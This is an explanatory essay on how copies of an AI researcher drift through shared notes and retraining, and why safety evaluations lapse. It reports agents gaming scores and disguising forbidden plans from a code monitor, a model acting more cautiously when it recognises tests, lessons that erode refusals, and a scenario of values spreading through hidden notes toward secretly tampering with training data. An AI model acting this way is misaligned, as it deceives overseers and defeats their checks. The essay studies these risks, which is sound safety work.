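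An obvious objection is that extra text of any kind might make a model less careful. To check this, the researchers removed the lessons and padded the system's instructions with additional detail until the prompt was as long as before. These are the results, in percent, for agents using ReasoningBank on BrowserART, a safety test for web agents:

| Model | Before learning | After learning | Same length, no lessons |
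|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The padding made little difference, so the content of the lessons must be responsible. Household robot tasks showed smaller rises, for example from 24.5% to 32.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Zhao and colleagues also found that GPT-4o behaved worse the more lessons it retrieved, even though each lesson was harmless by itself.

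Their explanation is that lessons from completed tasks nearly all describe how to get things done, with steps such as "open the form, fill it in, submit it", and contain very little about when to stop. An agent that reads several of them before a doubtful request has seen several examples of completing a task and none of refusing one. Adding records of refusals to the store lowered the attack success rate, but the agents then began to refuse harmless requests as well.

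Part of the rise in attack success comes from greater ability rather than greater willingness. In some of the cases that changed from safe to unsafe, the researchers found that the lessons had mainly helped the model format its output correctly, so that it could finish a harmful task it had previously failed to complete. These made up 0% to 17% of the cases on BrowserART, depending on the model, and 18% to 39% on the household tasks. In the remaining cases, the lessons had pushed the model towards action, so the rise still mostly reflects willingness.

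In the household runs, the rate rose sharply at first and then stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. Safety kept getting worse in runs of more than 800 steps, so the apparent plateau may be a slower decline in safety.

Shao and colleagues report a larger effect from a similar experiment. An agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing software problems and distilling strategies from its attempts. With these strategies in its context, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The size of the drop in refusals is surprising because fixing software doesn't require an agent to be less careful about malware. They also found safety losses in models trained on their own output.

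They also tested whether agents would follow a misleading record of success. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback on them. In one case, a medical agent that had earned good ratings for reassuring users told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. In more than 60% of cases, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had scored well before, against the interests of the user or the business. The histories were invented, so this result shows how strongly a bad record can influence a model but not how often such records would arise.

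Similar effects would arise in a population of researcher copies. If the copies get better ratings for reports with clean results, the store may accumulate advice to use whatever methods produce them. The copies' ordinary notes will be about finishing experiments, much as Zhao and colleagues' lessons were about finishing errands. Most requests in a research programme are not harmful, so the refusal figures do not apply directly. The closer parallel to refusing is stopping to ask, as a careful researcher would when a permission is unclear or a result looks too good to be true.

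### Notes that change as copies rewrite them

A growing store of notes needs tidying, usually by summarising. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) warn of *semantic drift*, in which repeated summaries gradually distort a fact. Suppose a copy writes that a test for deception caught 9 of 12 dishonest answers from one small model, and that a second run gave a worse result. A later copy shortens this to "the test catches most deception in small models". Another, merging several notes, writes "we have a working test for deception". This final claim is false, even though each summary is a fair shortening of the one before.

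Lam and colleagues point out that when agents rewrite their own memory, a mistake stays and later notes build on it. In a system that only looks things up, a mistake affects one answer. They describe a similar *procedural drift*, in which a poor way of working becomes established through repetition. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how fast either happens. Both problems are familiar from human institutions, though, and copies of one model may be worse than people at catching them because the copies are likely to find the same summaries plausible.

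Deleting old notes helps only partly. One forgetting rule that they describe gives each note a weight

*w* = exp(−(Δτ/η)^κ)

where Δτ is the time since an agent last retrieved the note successfully, η sets how quickly notes fade and κ sets the shape of the decline. When Δτ equals η, the weight has fallen to about 0.37, and the system removes or archives a note once its weight drops below a threshold. This clears out notes that no one uses. But the clock restarts with every successful retrieval, so a popular note never gets old, whether it is true or not. With thousands of copies reading the store, "we have a working test for deception" could easily stay fresh for years, while the accurate original fades because its wording matches fewer queries.

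### Goals that spread through the store

The notes that last are the ones that copies keep retrieving and rewriting, and this could apply to goals as well as facts. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, by Alex Mallen, describes how a rare disposition could become common in this way.

His example begins with an AI that, in some contexts, dislikes how its laboratory treats AI systems. It usually does something trivial about this, but occasionally a copy writes a striking note in a memory bank that humans can't read, encouraging later copies to care about the issue too. Those copies are then more likely to write such notes themselves. Eventually the concern could become strong and long-term enough to motivate a serious attempt to gain power, for example by secretly tampering with the data used to train future models.

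The argument depends on a selection effect. A copy with long-term aims has a reason to influence later copies, because they could pursue those aims, while a copy that cares only about its present task has no such reason. Of the values that might appear briefly somewhere in the population, long-term, influence-seeking ones are therefore the most likely to be written down and passed on. Mallen thinks many of these values are dangerous. Few copies need to have them at the start, so tests of the original model could easily miss them. They could spread through a shared codebase or a workplace chat as well as through a formal memory.

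Mallen calls the risk speculative and says there were no clear examples when he wrote. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* offers some indirect evidence in "spiral personas", characters that chatbots adopted in conversation with some users. These chatbots encouraged people to bring the character back in other chats, share prompts that would produce it and post descriptions of it online. So text that promotes its own copying can spread between instances of a model, though in this case human enthusiasts spread it. The essay describes an early form of the direct route, in which several Claude Code agents share one file of instructions while they work on a task.

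It also suggests a less sinister way for values to change. An agent that notices a conflict between two of its goals, such as being helpful and being honest, may reason about which should come first. If the agent records its conclusion in a shared store, the whole population could adopt it.

A reply on the Alignment Forum version of *The case for countermeasures* gives a reason to doubt that selection among written memories would produce power-seeking values. This selection is probably weaker and more benign than selection during training, so if such values did not emerge in training, they seem unlikely to emerge this way. According to the reply, this argument is weaker if a developer worked hard against scheming during training and did nothing afterwards. That exception might matter here, because most of the checks in the plan happen before the copies start work.

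The experiments on attack success support the milder part of the argument, that a general tendency to act rather than refuse can pass from one task to the next through notes without any copy intending it. They do not show a copy trying to recruit others. A fair test would start with a population in which only a few copies have some harmless but unusual aim, and measure how many have it after months of shared work.

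### Whether text can carry open-ended science

How far a population with fixed weights can drift depends on what it can learn from text. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field now largely treats continual learning as a question of managing context. Some people doubt that will be enough. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would not be solved within a few years. Ilya Sutskever agreed, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sounded more optimistic.

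In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Steven Byrnes makes the most specific case for a limit. He imagines a language model whose developers removed linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from the training data, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He asks whether the model could answer hard questions that the books don't directly cover and go on to develop the subject further, and he strongly predicts that it could not.

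His reason is that a model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, each building on the results of the layers below. Someone cannot understand eigenvectors without understanding matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without understanding matrices. If the weights contain none of these ideas, the model has to work them all out in order within those layers. It can write notes to itself, but it starts the next token at the bottom layer with the same weights, so the notes are like more pages of a textbook it cannot understand. A human student's notes make sense to her because weeks of reading have changed her brain, and they would not have helped her much on the first day.

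Another participant attributes the limit to the model's number of layers. Learning usually means making a guess, seeing how well it does, adjusting it and repeating. In one pass, a model with *D* layers can make at most a number of adjustments proportional to *D*, however long its context is.

Byrnes's main opponent in the discussion, whom the others call Alex, replies that writing removes the limit. The model can put what its top layer has worked out into a sentence, and the bottom layer receives that sentence as input on the next pass. A model could learn through trial and error to write explanations that suit its own early layers, try several when one fails, and build up an understanding over many passes. Byrnes answers that textbooks already contain good explanations and that no text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that lacks the background.

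I think this leaves less disagreement than the exchange suggests.

Alex accepts that current models would fail the linear algebra test and claims only that a future one might pass. He also doubts that automating AI research requires anything so demanding. Statistics, machine learning and software engineering are mature subjects, models have already learned them in training, and there is still plenty of useful work that needs few new concepts.

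*Prosaic Continual Learning* takes the same view of jobs in general. Most of what an employee learns at work is information about the company, its preferences and its past mistakes, and written notes can hold all of it. According to the essay, real gains in intelligence would have to wait for the next model, but little beyond notes is needed when a new model comes out every few months.

Byrnes cites some evidence that existing models get their understanding from training rather than from context. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and models struggle with large private codebases whose parts depend on each other in unusual ways. Both facts have other explanations, since training data would be valuable even if models learned well from context, and a large codebase is hard for any newcomer. But *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* also cites models' trouble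 with interrelated complexity, and says there is a strong case that some parts of effective continual learning need changes to the weights.

Updating a model's context and training its weights may work best together. *Learning, Fast and Slow* describes a method that improves both at the same time, in which the context stores what is specific to a task. On reasoning tasks, the method needed as little as a third of the data that training the weights alone did, and it reached a higher final score.

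The linear algebra experiment could settle much of the dispute, but nobody had run it at the time of the exchange. It would compare three versions of the same model: one without the textbooks, one with the textbooks in context and unlimited room for notes, and one whose weights had been trained on the textbooks. All three would try new problems that the books do not solve. If the version with notes did about as well as the retrained one, Byrnes would be wrong. If it did little better than the version without books while the retrained one succeeded, he would be right about that model. If all three failed, the test would not show whether notes can replace retraining, because the model might be too weak either way. Even a clear failure of the version with notes would not settle Alex's forecast about later models, so researchers would have to repeat the test as models improve.

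Even if Byrnes is right, the capabilities of a population with fixed weights could still drift. Finding security flaws, running experiments faster and managing other copies mostly involve concepts that the models already have, so notes could keep improving those skills. His argument would not apply to shared programs, because a copy can run a program it does not understand. The limit would apply to work that needs new ideas, and alignment research may need many of them. The population could then get better at engineering and security while making little progress on alignment, the problem its developers built it to solve. That would give the developers a strong reason to change the weights.

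## Retraining the model on its copies' research

Developers can put what the copies have learned into the model's weights in two ways. They can train the model on the copies' output, or they can use the copies' discoveries to improve the training itself.

Suppose a copy spends a month working out why a large training run keeps failing. If developers train the next model on the record of that work, every new copy will start with some of the same skill at tracing faults. The copy may also have discovered that the run needs only half as much data if the examples come in a different order. If developers adopt that order, every later model will learn faster, even if it isn't trained on the record. Training on the record passes on what the best copies did, but a better training method can improve skills that none of the copies has practised.

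### Training on successful attempts

The first route usually takes the form of a loop:

1. The model makes many attempts at each of a large set of tasks.
2. A checker marks each attempt right or wrong. It might run a program against a set of tests, or compare an answer with the known one.
3. The developer keeps the successful attempts, with the reasoning that led to them.
4. The developer trains the model on those attempts, which makes similar ones more likely in future.
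5. The retrained model starts again, often on harder tasks.

In 2017, Anthony, Tian and Barber used a version of this idea, which they called *expert iteration*, to train a neural network to play the board game Hex. A slow search through possible moves played better than the network could by itself, so they trained the network to imitate the search, and the improved network then made the search stronger. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues applied a similar loop, called STaR, to written reasoning. Their model explained its answers to questions, and they trained it on the explanations that had led to the right answer.

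The common form today is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). An automatic verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*).

How much the loop can teach depends on how often the model already succeeds. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

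1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a copy has a 5% chance of solving a task, it has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. The developer will usually have two or three good solutions to train on, and that training may make a single copy much more reliable. If the chance is only 0.1%, 64 attempts have about a 6% chance of producing a success, so the developer will usually have nothing to train on.

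Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain what happens when every attempt fails. A popular version of RLVR scores each attempt in a group by its *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation + a small constant)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all 64 attempts at a task fail, every reward is 0 and the average is 0, so every advantage is also 0. The task therefore has no effect on the reward-based part of training, no matter how many times the model fails it.

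The model can still become able to learn from the hard task by first training on easier, related ones. If that training raises its success rate on the hard task from 0.1% to 1%, 64 attempts will produce at least one success about 47% of the time, so the hard task can supply training data in the next round. The loop can therefore keep extending the range of tasks the model learns from, as long as there are always some tasks just beyond what the model does reliably.

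A large population also makes more attempts. If 10,000 copies each try the 0.1% task once, about ten should succeed. A developer who can recognise those ten solutions and train the model on them may make every copy able to do the task.

### What a faulty checker lets through

Recognising the ten solutions may be the hard part. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts 5% of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

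*p* / (*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

| Success rate of one attempt | At least one success in 64 attempts | Right answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 51% |
| 1% | 47% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2% |

About half of the new training data would be wrong on the 5% task, and nearly all of it would be on the 0.1% task, because there the checker accepts about 500 wrong answers from the 10,000 copies along with the ten right ones. Training on that data would mostly teach the model to make the kind of mistake that the checker misses.

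A second checker helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If both have to accept an answer, only 0.25% of wrong answers get through. On the task where 0.1% of answers are right, the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 2% to about 29%. However, two copies of one model are unlikely to make fully independent mistakes. The language-model judge in the ReasoningBank experiments was also much less accurate than this hypothetical checker.

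Checking the steps of an answer as well as the result can help too. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports controlled experiments on arithmetic problems in which rewarding correct intermediate steps reduced reward hacking, where a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. The researchers had generated the problems themselves, so they knew the correct steps for each one, which nobody does for an open research question.

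This route should therefore cause the most drift in skills that developers can check easily and accurately. They can check programs with a good set of tests, and they can check whether an attack gets into a test system. Formal mathematics has the best checkers of all. Retraining helps much less with deciding which research question matters, or whether an honesty test on a weak model reveals anything about a strong one. It may leave those skills unchanged while improving skills that are dangerous and easy to check.

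### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They usually test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 shows what a model does reliably, and pass@256 shows roughly what it can do at all.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with a single attempt per problem, but the original *base* models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 kept falling.

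Their explanation is that RLVR concentrates a model's attempts on approaches that have earned rewards. The model then succeeds more often on problems that suit those approaches, but stops trying some unusual approaches that would have solved other problems. On a hard mathematics competition, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could.

A base model given hundreds of attempts might just be guessing the answers. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. They found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes every test.

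*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) provides more recent evidence for the same conclusion. It examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. The original model solved all of them within 64 attempts, and a single attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time on average. Much of the improvement in short training runs came from learning to format answers properly, but longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

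The best evidence for new abilities comes from experiments that control everything a model has seen. Zhang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic stories and measured difficulty by the number of operations in a problem. The models first learned from problems with 2 to 10 operations. RLVR on problems in that range improved pass@1 there but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But RLVR on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42%. Training on problems that were too hard helped much less.

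Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sides are studying tasks of different difficulty. RLVR adds little on tasks that the original training covered well, but it can extend a model's ability on tasks at its "edge of competence". They also recommend retesting a model as it improves, because tasks that used to be too hard will move into the useful range. This happens in the worked example, where a success rate rises from 0.1% to 1%.

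The model also needs to have some of the basic skills already. In another of their experiments, RLVR failed to carry the models' reasoning over to a new kind of story if stories of that kind had made up 0.1% or less of the original training data. With 1%, the transfer worked well. A population of researchers would probably make faster progress in a neglected area of programming than in a science whose basic ideas were missing from the model's training.

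Cai and colleagues gave a little outside help to five larger models, with about 7 or 8 billion weights each. In each of three rounds, they found problems near the limit of what a model could do in 256 attempts, had a teacher write worked solutions to 20 of them, and then ran RLVR. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it slightly. Yue and colleagues likewise found that training a model on a stronger model's solutions expanded what it could do, whereas RLVR alone did not.

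In a research programme, the teacher could be a human colleague or another copy with better notes. If a shared library lets some copies solve a problem that a copy without it cannot, a developer could train the model on their solutions, and the retrained model might keep part of the gain without the library. This was not tested in these experiments, but it would combine retraining with the learning described in the previous section, and each could make up for a limit of the other.

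*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues for new abilities on different grounds, holding that training a model on small tasks it can already solve lets it combine them into longer lines of reasoning that the base model never produced. Arithmetic shows why this is plausible. A copy that gets each step of a 50-step project right 90% of the time will complete the whole project about 0.5% of the time. If retraining raises its success rate on each step to 99%, it will complete the project about 60% of the time. No single step is new to the copy, but an evaluator who tested it on whole projects would rightly say that it had gained a new ability.

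These experiments used models far smaller than the ones that would do AI research. Zhang and colleagues' models had only 100 million weights. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that longer training or many-step interaction with an environment might produce new abilities, and leading companies now train their models on many-step work. The dispute is therefore still open for the larger models that would do AI research.

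Even if retraining only makes existing abilities more reliable, capability drift is a problem, because a single copy will succeed more often and a safety case based on one attempt per task will be out of date. Evaluators could prepare for this by giving the snapshot hundreds of attempts at each dangerous task. If Yue and colleagues are right, the results would give a rough upper limit on how capable this kind of retraining could make one copy. The limit would apply only to the tasks tested, not to long projects made up of them.

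Retraining may affect the population's capability differently from that of each copy. A population with thousands of copies and a good checker can already solve a problem if one copy in a thousand succeeds. Making every copy reliable on that problem saves a lot of computing power but may not let the population solve anything new. If training also removes unusual approaches, as it did in Yue and colleagues' experiments, each copy could improve while the population became less able to solve the problems that few copies can solve.

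### Models that learn from their own output

The loss of unusual approaches is a mild form of *model collapse*, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. In model collapse, a series of models, each trained on the previous one's output, gradually drifts away from the original data. Rare content disappears first. If one in a thousand of a model's documents mentions an experimental technique, and the next model is trained on 1,000 of those documents, there is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 mentions it. In that case, no later model in the series can learn the technique. After enough generations, the output becomes narrow and eventually makes little sense.

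Model collapse may not limit drift, because whether a model gets worse as it keeps training on its own research depends on what happens to the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compared two methods, replacing the old data with new data in each generation and adding the new data to the old. In a simple mathematical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, while adding to it keeps the error below π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first generation's error, no matter how many generations follow. The paper's experiments with language and image models showed the same contrast.

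AI companies have good reason to keep their original data. They would also use tests and experiments to select from the copies' output, which adds information from outside the model, so collapse is unlikely to keep a population at its vetted level. Collapse is more likely in subjects where the checks are poor, because the selected material then contains whatever the model already tends to write.

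In most of this work, people decide when to retrain and what to include, but a model can take over part of that job. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a model reads a new passage and writes its own training material about it, such as a list of implications. The researchers train the model on this material, then ask it questions about the passage without showing it again. When the answers improve, they reward the model for the material it wrote, so it gradually learns to write more useful training material.

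A model with 7 billion weights answered 33.5% of such questions after training on the passages alone and 47.0% after training on material it had learned to write. It answered 46.3% after training on material from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. The researchers also tested the system on a small set of visual puzzles, which they had picked because a good choice of training could solve them. The system succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% when the model had not practised choosing its own training.

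The SEAL model also got worse at answering questions about earlier passages as it learned new ones. In a research population, this forgetting would make drift harder to track, since the copies could lose a skill that evaluators had confirmed, such as noticing a flawed experiment, while they gained others. Developers can reduce it by mixing old material into the new training, but they have to know which skills they want to keep.

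A model can also lose caution. Shao and colleagues, whose experiments with stored strategies appear in the previous section, also tested models that had trained themselves. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model invents programming tasks and solves them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. In another, the model generates its own environments and planning tasks. A third method picks tasks for a computer-using agent based on its recent failures.

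In tests by Shao and colleagues, every model became less safe after training on data it had generated itself. The computer-using agent got worse in most categories of risk. It began to carry out some harmful instructions that it had refused before training, and to click on phishing websites that it had avoided. The self-generated data contained nothing openly harmful, so removing dangerous examples would not have prevented the decline in safety.

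The researchers ran Absolute-Zero for 200 steps on two models, tested them every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually. In another of their experiments, an agent that learned through memory stayed stable for a long time, then deteriorated suddenly after it received a high rating for an unjustified refund. Evaluators have more chances to notice a gradual decline, but only if they compare each version with the original snapshot.

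Some of the Absolute-Zero models started as base models, which have little safety training to lose, so the results are weaker evidence about a carefully aligned researcher. But the other method that used self-generated data started from a model with ordinary instruction training, and its safety fell too. Shao and colleagues then gave one Absolute-Zero model extra safety training to try to repair it. Its share of safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

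### When copies discover training methods

The second route needs a copy that can find better training methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this ability directly in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026). They asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to remove ten kinds of bad behaviour from small models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights.

For each kind of behaviour, four agents first surveyed the literature. Then five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result and added it to a leaderboard that all five could read. The researchers could not use test questions or copy answers from Claude or any larger model, so any improvement had to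 come from the method.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a small model was honest in 60% of cases and rose to 80%, for example, the method had closed half of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean over three to five tests, which falls to zero if a method makes no progress on one of them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner then applied the chosen methods to larger models:

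| Behaviour | Share of the gap closed | Size of the larger model, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | 82% | 4.5× |
| Following instructions hidden in data | 79% | 2× |
| Giving in to jailbreaks | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | 60% | 2× |
| Violating privacy | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | 41% | 4.7× |
| Making unsupported claims | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 2× |
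| Agreeing with a user's mistakes | 26% | 2× |

The percentages are for the original small models. On another test that the automated researchers never saw, the top method beat the untrained model on all ten behaviours, and the benefit remained on the larger models. The improvements also appeared in most conversations with an automated auditor that generated new situations to provoke the bad behaviour.

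For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans could not see results and revise their ideas, while the automated team chose its best from about 150 scored methods for each behaviour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore do not call it a direct comparison. The result shows that agents can search through many possible methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour each, but it is weaker evidence on whether they have better ideas than people.

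Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference, and most of their methods were variations on ideas in the literature. For the problem of agreeing with a user's mistakes, 98% of the methods trained the small model on its own corrected answers. Across all ten behaviours, 74% of the methods used material the target model had written. The two routes therefore overlap in practice, because many of the new methods were better ways of training a model on its own output.

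The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a better score by chance. In a few cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed its code. None of these became a reported method, but the monitoring would need to work just as well on a population with stronger reasons to hide what it was doing.

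#### The effect on general ability

The study matters for drift mainly because it shows that the second route exists. Its aim was to improve the small models' behaviour rather than their ability, and they did not become generally more capable. Scores on a broad knowledge test stayed level or rose for eight of the ten chosen methods, and school mathematics scores did so for seven. The ability to follow detailed instructions fell with all ten methods, and by 9.5 to 12 percentage points with five of them.

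The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but their tests were too small to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. If a developer repeated this check after every update, small losses could add up unnoticed, and so could gains in dangerous abilities if the tests for those were equally imprecise.

The same arrangement could search for methods that make models better at programming or science if it were given a different score to improve. The results don't prove that it would work equally well, but ability tests provide the fast, automatic feedback that the search depends on, and companies have strong reasons to try.

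The experiment closest to the plan for automated alignment used stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix all ten behaviours in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received only some of its alignment training. Sonnet was slightly weaker, scoring 156 on a general capability index against Opus's 158. It could create training data but not invent new training methods.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested over 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 examples and reached 65% on the automated audit, compared with 72% for the version of Opus that Anthropic released after full alignment training. This shows that a weaker model can help to train a slightly stronger one, which every round of the plan requires. It does not show that Sonnet's version of Opus was nearly as well aligned overall as the released one, because the audit covered only the ten behaviours that Sonnet was trying to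 fix.

In all of these experiments, the agents improved other models, and the methods they found were never used to retrain the agents themselves. Drift through this route would begin when a developer used a population's discoveries to retrain that population, or to build its replacement without a new safety case.

### Whether improvement feeds on itself

If developers do close the loop, each improvement could make the next one come sooner. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that this makes automated AI research different from human research, where the researchers themselves do not become much faster or smarter. He represents the claim with a short equation. If *C* is the ability of an AI to do AI research, and the rate of progress is proportional to that ability, then

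d*C*/d*t* = *kC*

and ability grows exponentially from its starting value *C*₀:

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ e^(*kt*)

The conclusion follows directly from the assumption that twice the ability produces twice the progress. Lermen acknowledges assuming that automated research can overcome slow experiments, limited data and hardware, and the increasing difficulty of finding good ideas. If those obstacles grow as ability does, doubling a population's ability may produce much less than double the progress.

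A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a population starts by improving at 1% a week:

| How progress depends on ability | Ability after one year | After five years | Time to rise 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not | 1.52 times | 3.6 times | 10 weeks |
| It grows with the square root of ability | 1.59 times | 5.3 times | 9.8 weeks |
| It grows in proportion to ability, as Lermen assumes | 1.68 times | 13.5 times | 9.5 weeks |

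Lermen's assumption about self-amplification makes a very large difference over five years but hardly any over the first few months. By then the population's ability has not changed enough to affect its rate of progress. A safety case that tolerates only a small rise in ability would therefore fail at nearly the same time whether or not the assumption is right. That time depends mainly on how fast the population improves at the start.

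Lermen supports his argument with existing trends. The computing power available for AI has been doubling about every seven months, while better methods have halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Together, these trends double effective computing power about every 3.7 months. They show that fast exponential progress is possible, but they are weak evidence that AI progress speeds up further AI progress. Most of the progress came from human researchers with rapidly growing resources, and exponentially growing resources could still produce steady exponential progress even if ideas were getting harder to find.

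The Anthropic study also shows how slow experiments could limit the effect. Its agents could try about 150 methods in two days because each training run took only half an hour. If each run had taken two days, the same five agents would have needed about 60 days, and smarter agents could have saved time only by choosing better experiments or finding smaller ones that gave the same information. Tests of a model's ability usually give faster feedback than tests of its alignment. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect slow experiments to affect alignment in particular, since some failures may appear only after a model has worked on something for days.

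Lermen similarly argues that automation will favour capability research, because the number of problems a program solves can be scored objectively, while honesty and willingness to accept correction are hard to define, and a capable model may behave well only when it recognises a test. The Anthropic results show that some alignment problems do have scores that agents can improve. But those were familiar problems with public tests, and a new kind of failure would have no test at first. If the copies' research is used to train the next model, their ability could rise much faster than their capacity to find out whether that model is safe.

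A direct test of self-amplification would compare two populations with the same computing power and research goal. Developers would regularly retrain one on its own discoveries and leave the other's weights unchanged. If the retrained population's rate of progress rose with its ability, the result would support Lermen's equation, and the size of the increase would show how close the rate was to being proportional to ability. If both populations kept improving at about the same rate, slow experiments or harder problems would more likely be limiting progress.

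## Why a passed evaluation goes out of date, and how soon

Evaluators can test a system only as it is at the time, but a developer may rely on their result for months. How long the result stays useful depends on how fast the system learns, how long testing takes and how much capability the system can gain before the safety case no longer holds.

### What a test result covers

When evaluators apply a result to the deployed system, they assume that the system would give the same range of answers on any day and to any user, which Pacchiardi and colleagues call temporal and user invariance. This assumption is reasonable for a frozen model, because the developer waits for the evaluation report and then releases the model it describes.

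The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change as it works. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware and has little ability to exploit known vulnerabilities. Over the next six months, it talks to security researchers about vulnerabilities, for legitimate reasons, and gets better at exploiting them. It also learns that users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, so it refuses less often. It may even learn to recognise the formal style of test questions and answer them more cautiously than others. The original evaluation results are no longer accurate, even though nobody has attacked CodeBot.

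The essay restricts its argument to learning in the weights. A developer can delete a harmful document from a store of notes, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. The ReasoningBank results showed, however, that notes can also make a test result out of date.

In a research population, the question of user invariance becomes whether copies working on different projects stay alike. If each copy keeps a private notebook, they will gradually become different systems, and evaluators may learn little about the others by testing one. A shared memory keeps the copies more alike, so one set of tests can cover most of the population. But that memory collects every copy's experience, so the system evaluators must keep up with may change much faster.

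Developers also watch systems after release, with filters on what a system produces and monitors that read its written reasoning. They tune these safeguards on the system that evaluators tested, so the safeguards can go out of date along with the evaluation. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that such a monitor may raise alarms about things the system has since learned to do properly, and miss new kinds of failure as the system's reasoning changes.

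### The last-mover advantage

At present, a developer first makes a model capable, then trains it to behave well, then tests it and adds safeguards. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls the benefit of this order the *last-mover advantage*. The safety team sees the finished model, and no later training undoes the team's work.

Continual learning removes the advantage because the system keeps changing after the safety team has finished. The essay compares work after release to an extra phase of training with a new objective, doing well at the assigned job. In the earlier phases, developers can choose examples that won't teach bad habits, but they have much less control over what happens to a research agent in an ordinary month.

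Continued learning weakens *data filtering*, in which developers leave dangerous material out of the training data. A frozen model may still find that material online, but it can absorb only so much in one session, whereas a system that learns could study it for months. It could also learn about the developer's latest monitoring, if its work gives it access to that information. If a snapshot fails at a dangerous task only because it lacks information, the test result stops being valid once the population finds that information.

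Audits also become harder as the system's memory grows. Automated tools can put a model through thousands of scenarios, but usually with little or nothing in its memory. After months of research, the memory may contain long chains of events. For example, a failed experiment in March might lead to a rule in April, and the rule to a shortcut that every copy is using by May. Evaluators can invent a memory of the same size, but realistic chains like this one are much harder to invent. They can test the real system at intervals, which costs a lot more, or test it without a realistic memory and hope that the results carry over. The essay expresses cautious optimism that the results will carry over if the system stores what it learns as text and its updates are *bounded*, meaning they cannot take it arbitrarily far from the tested snapshot.

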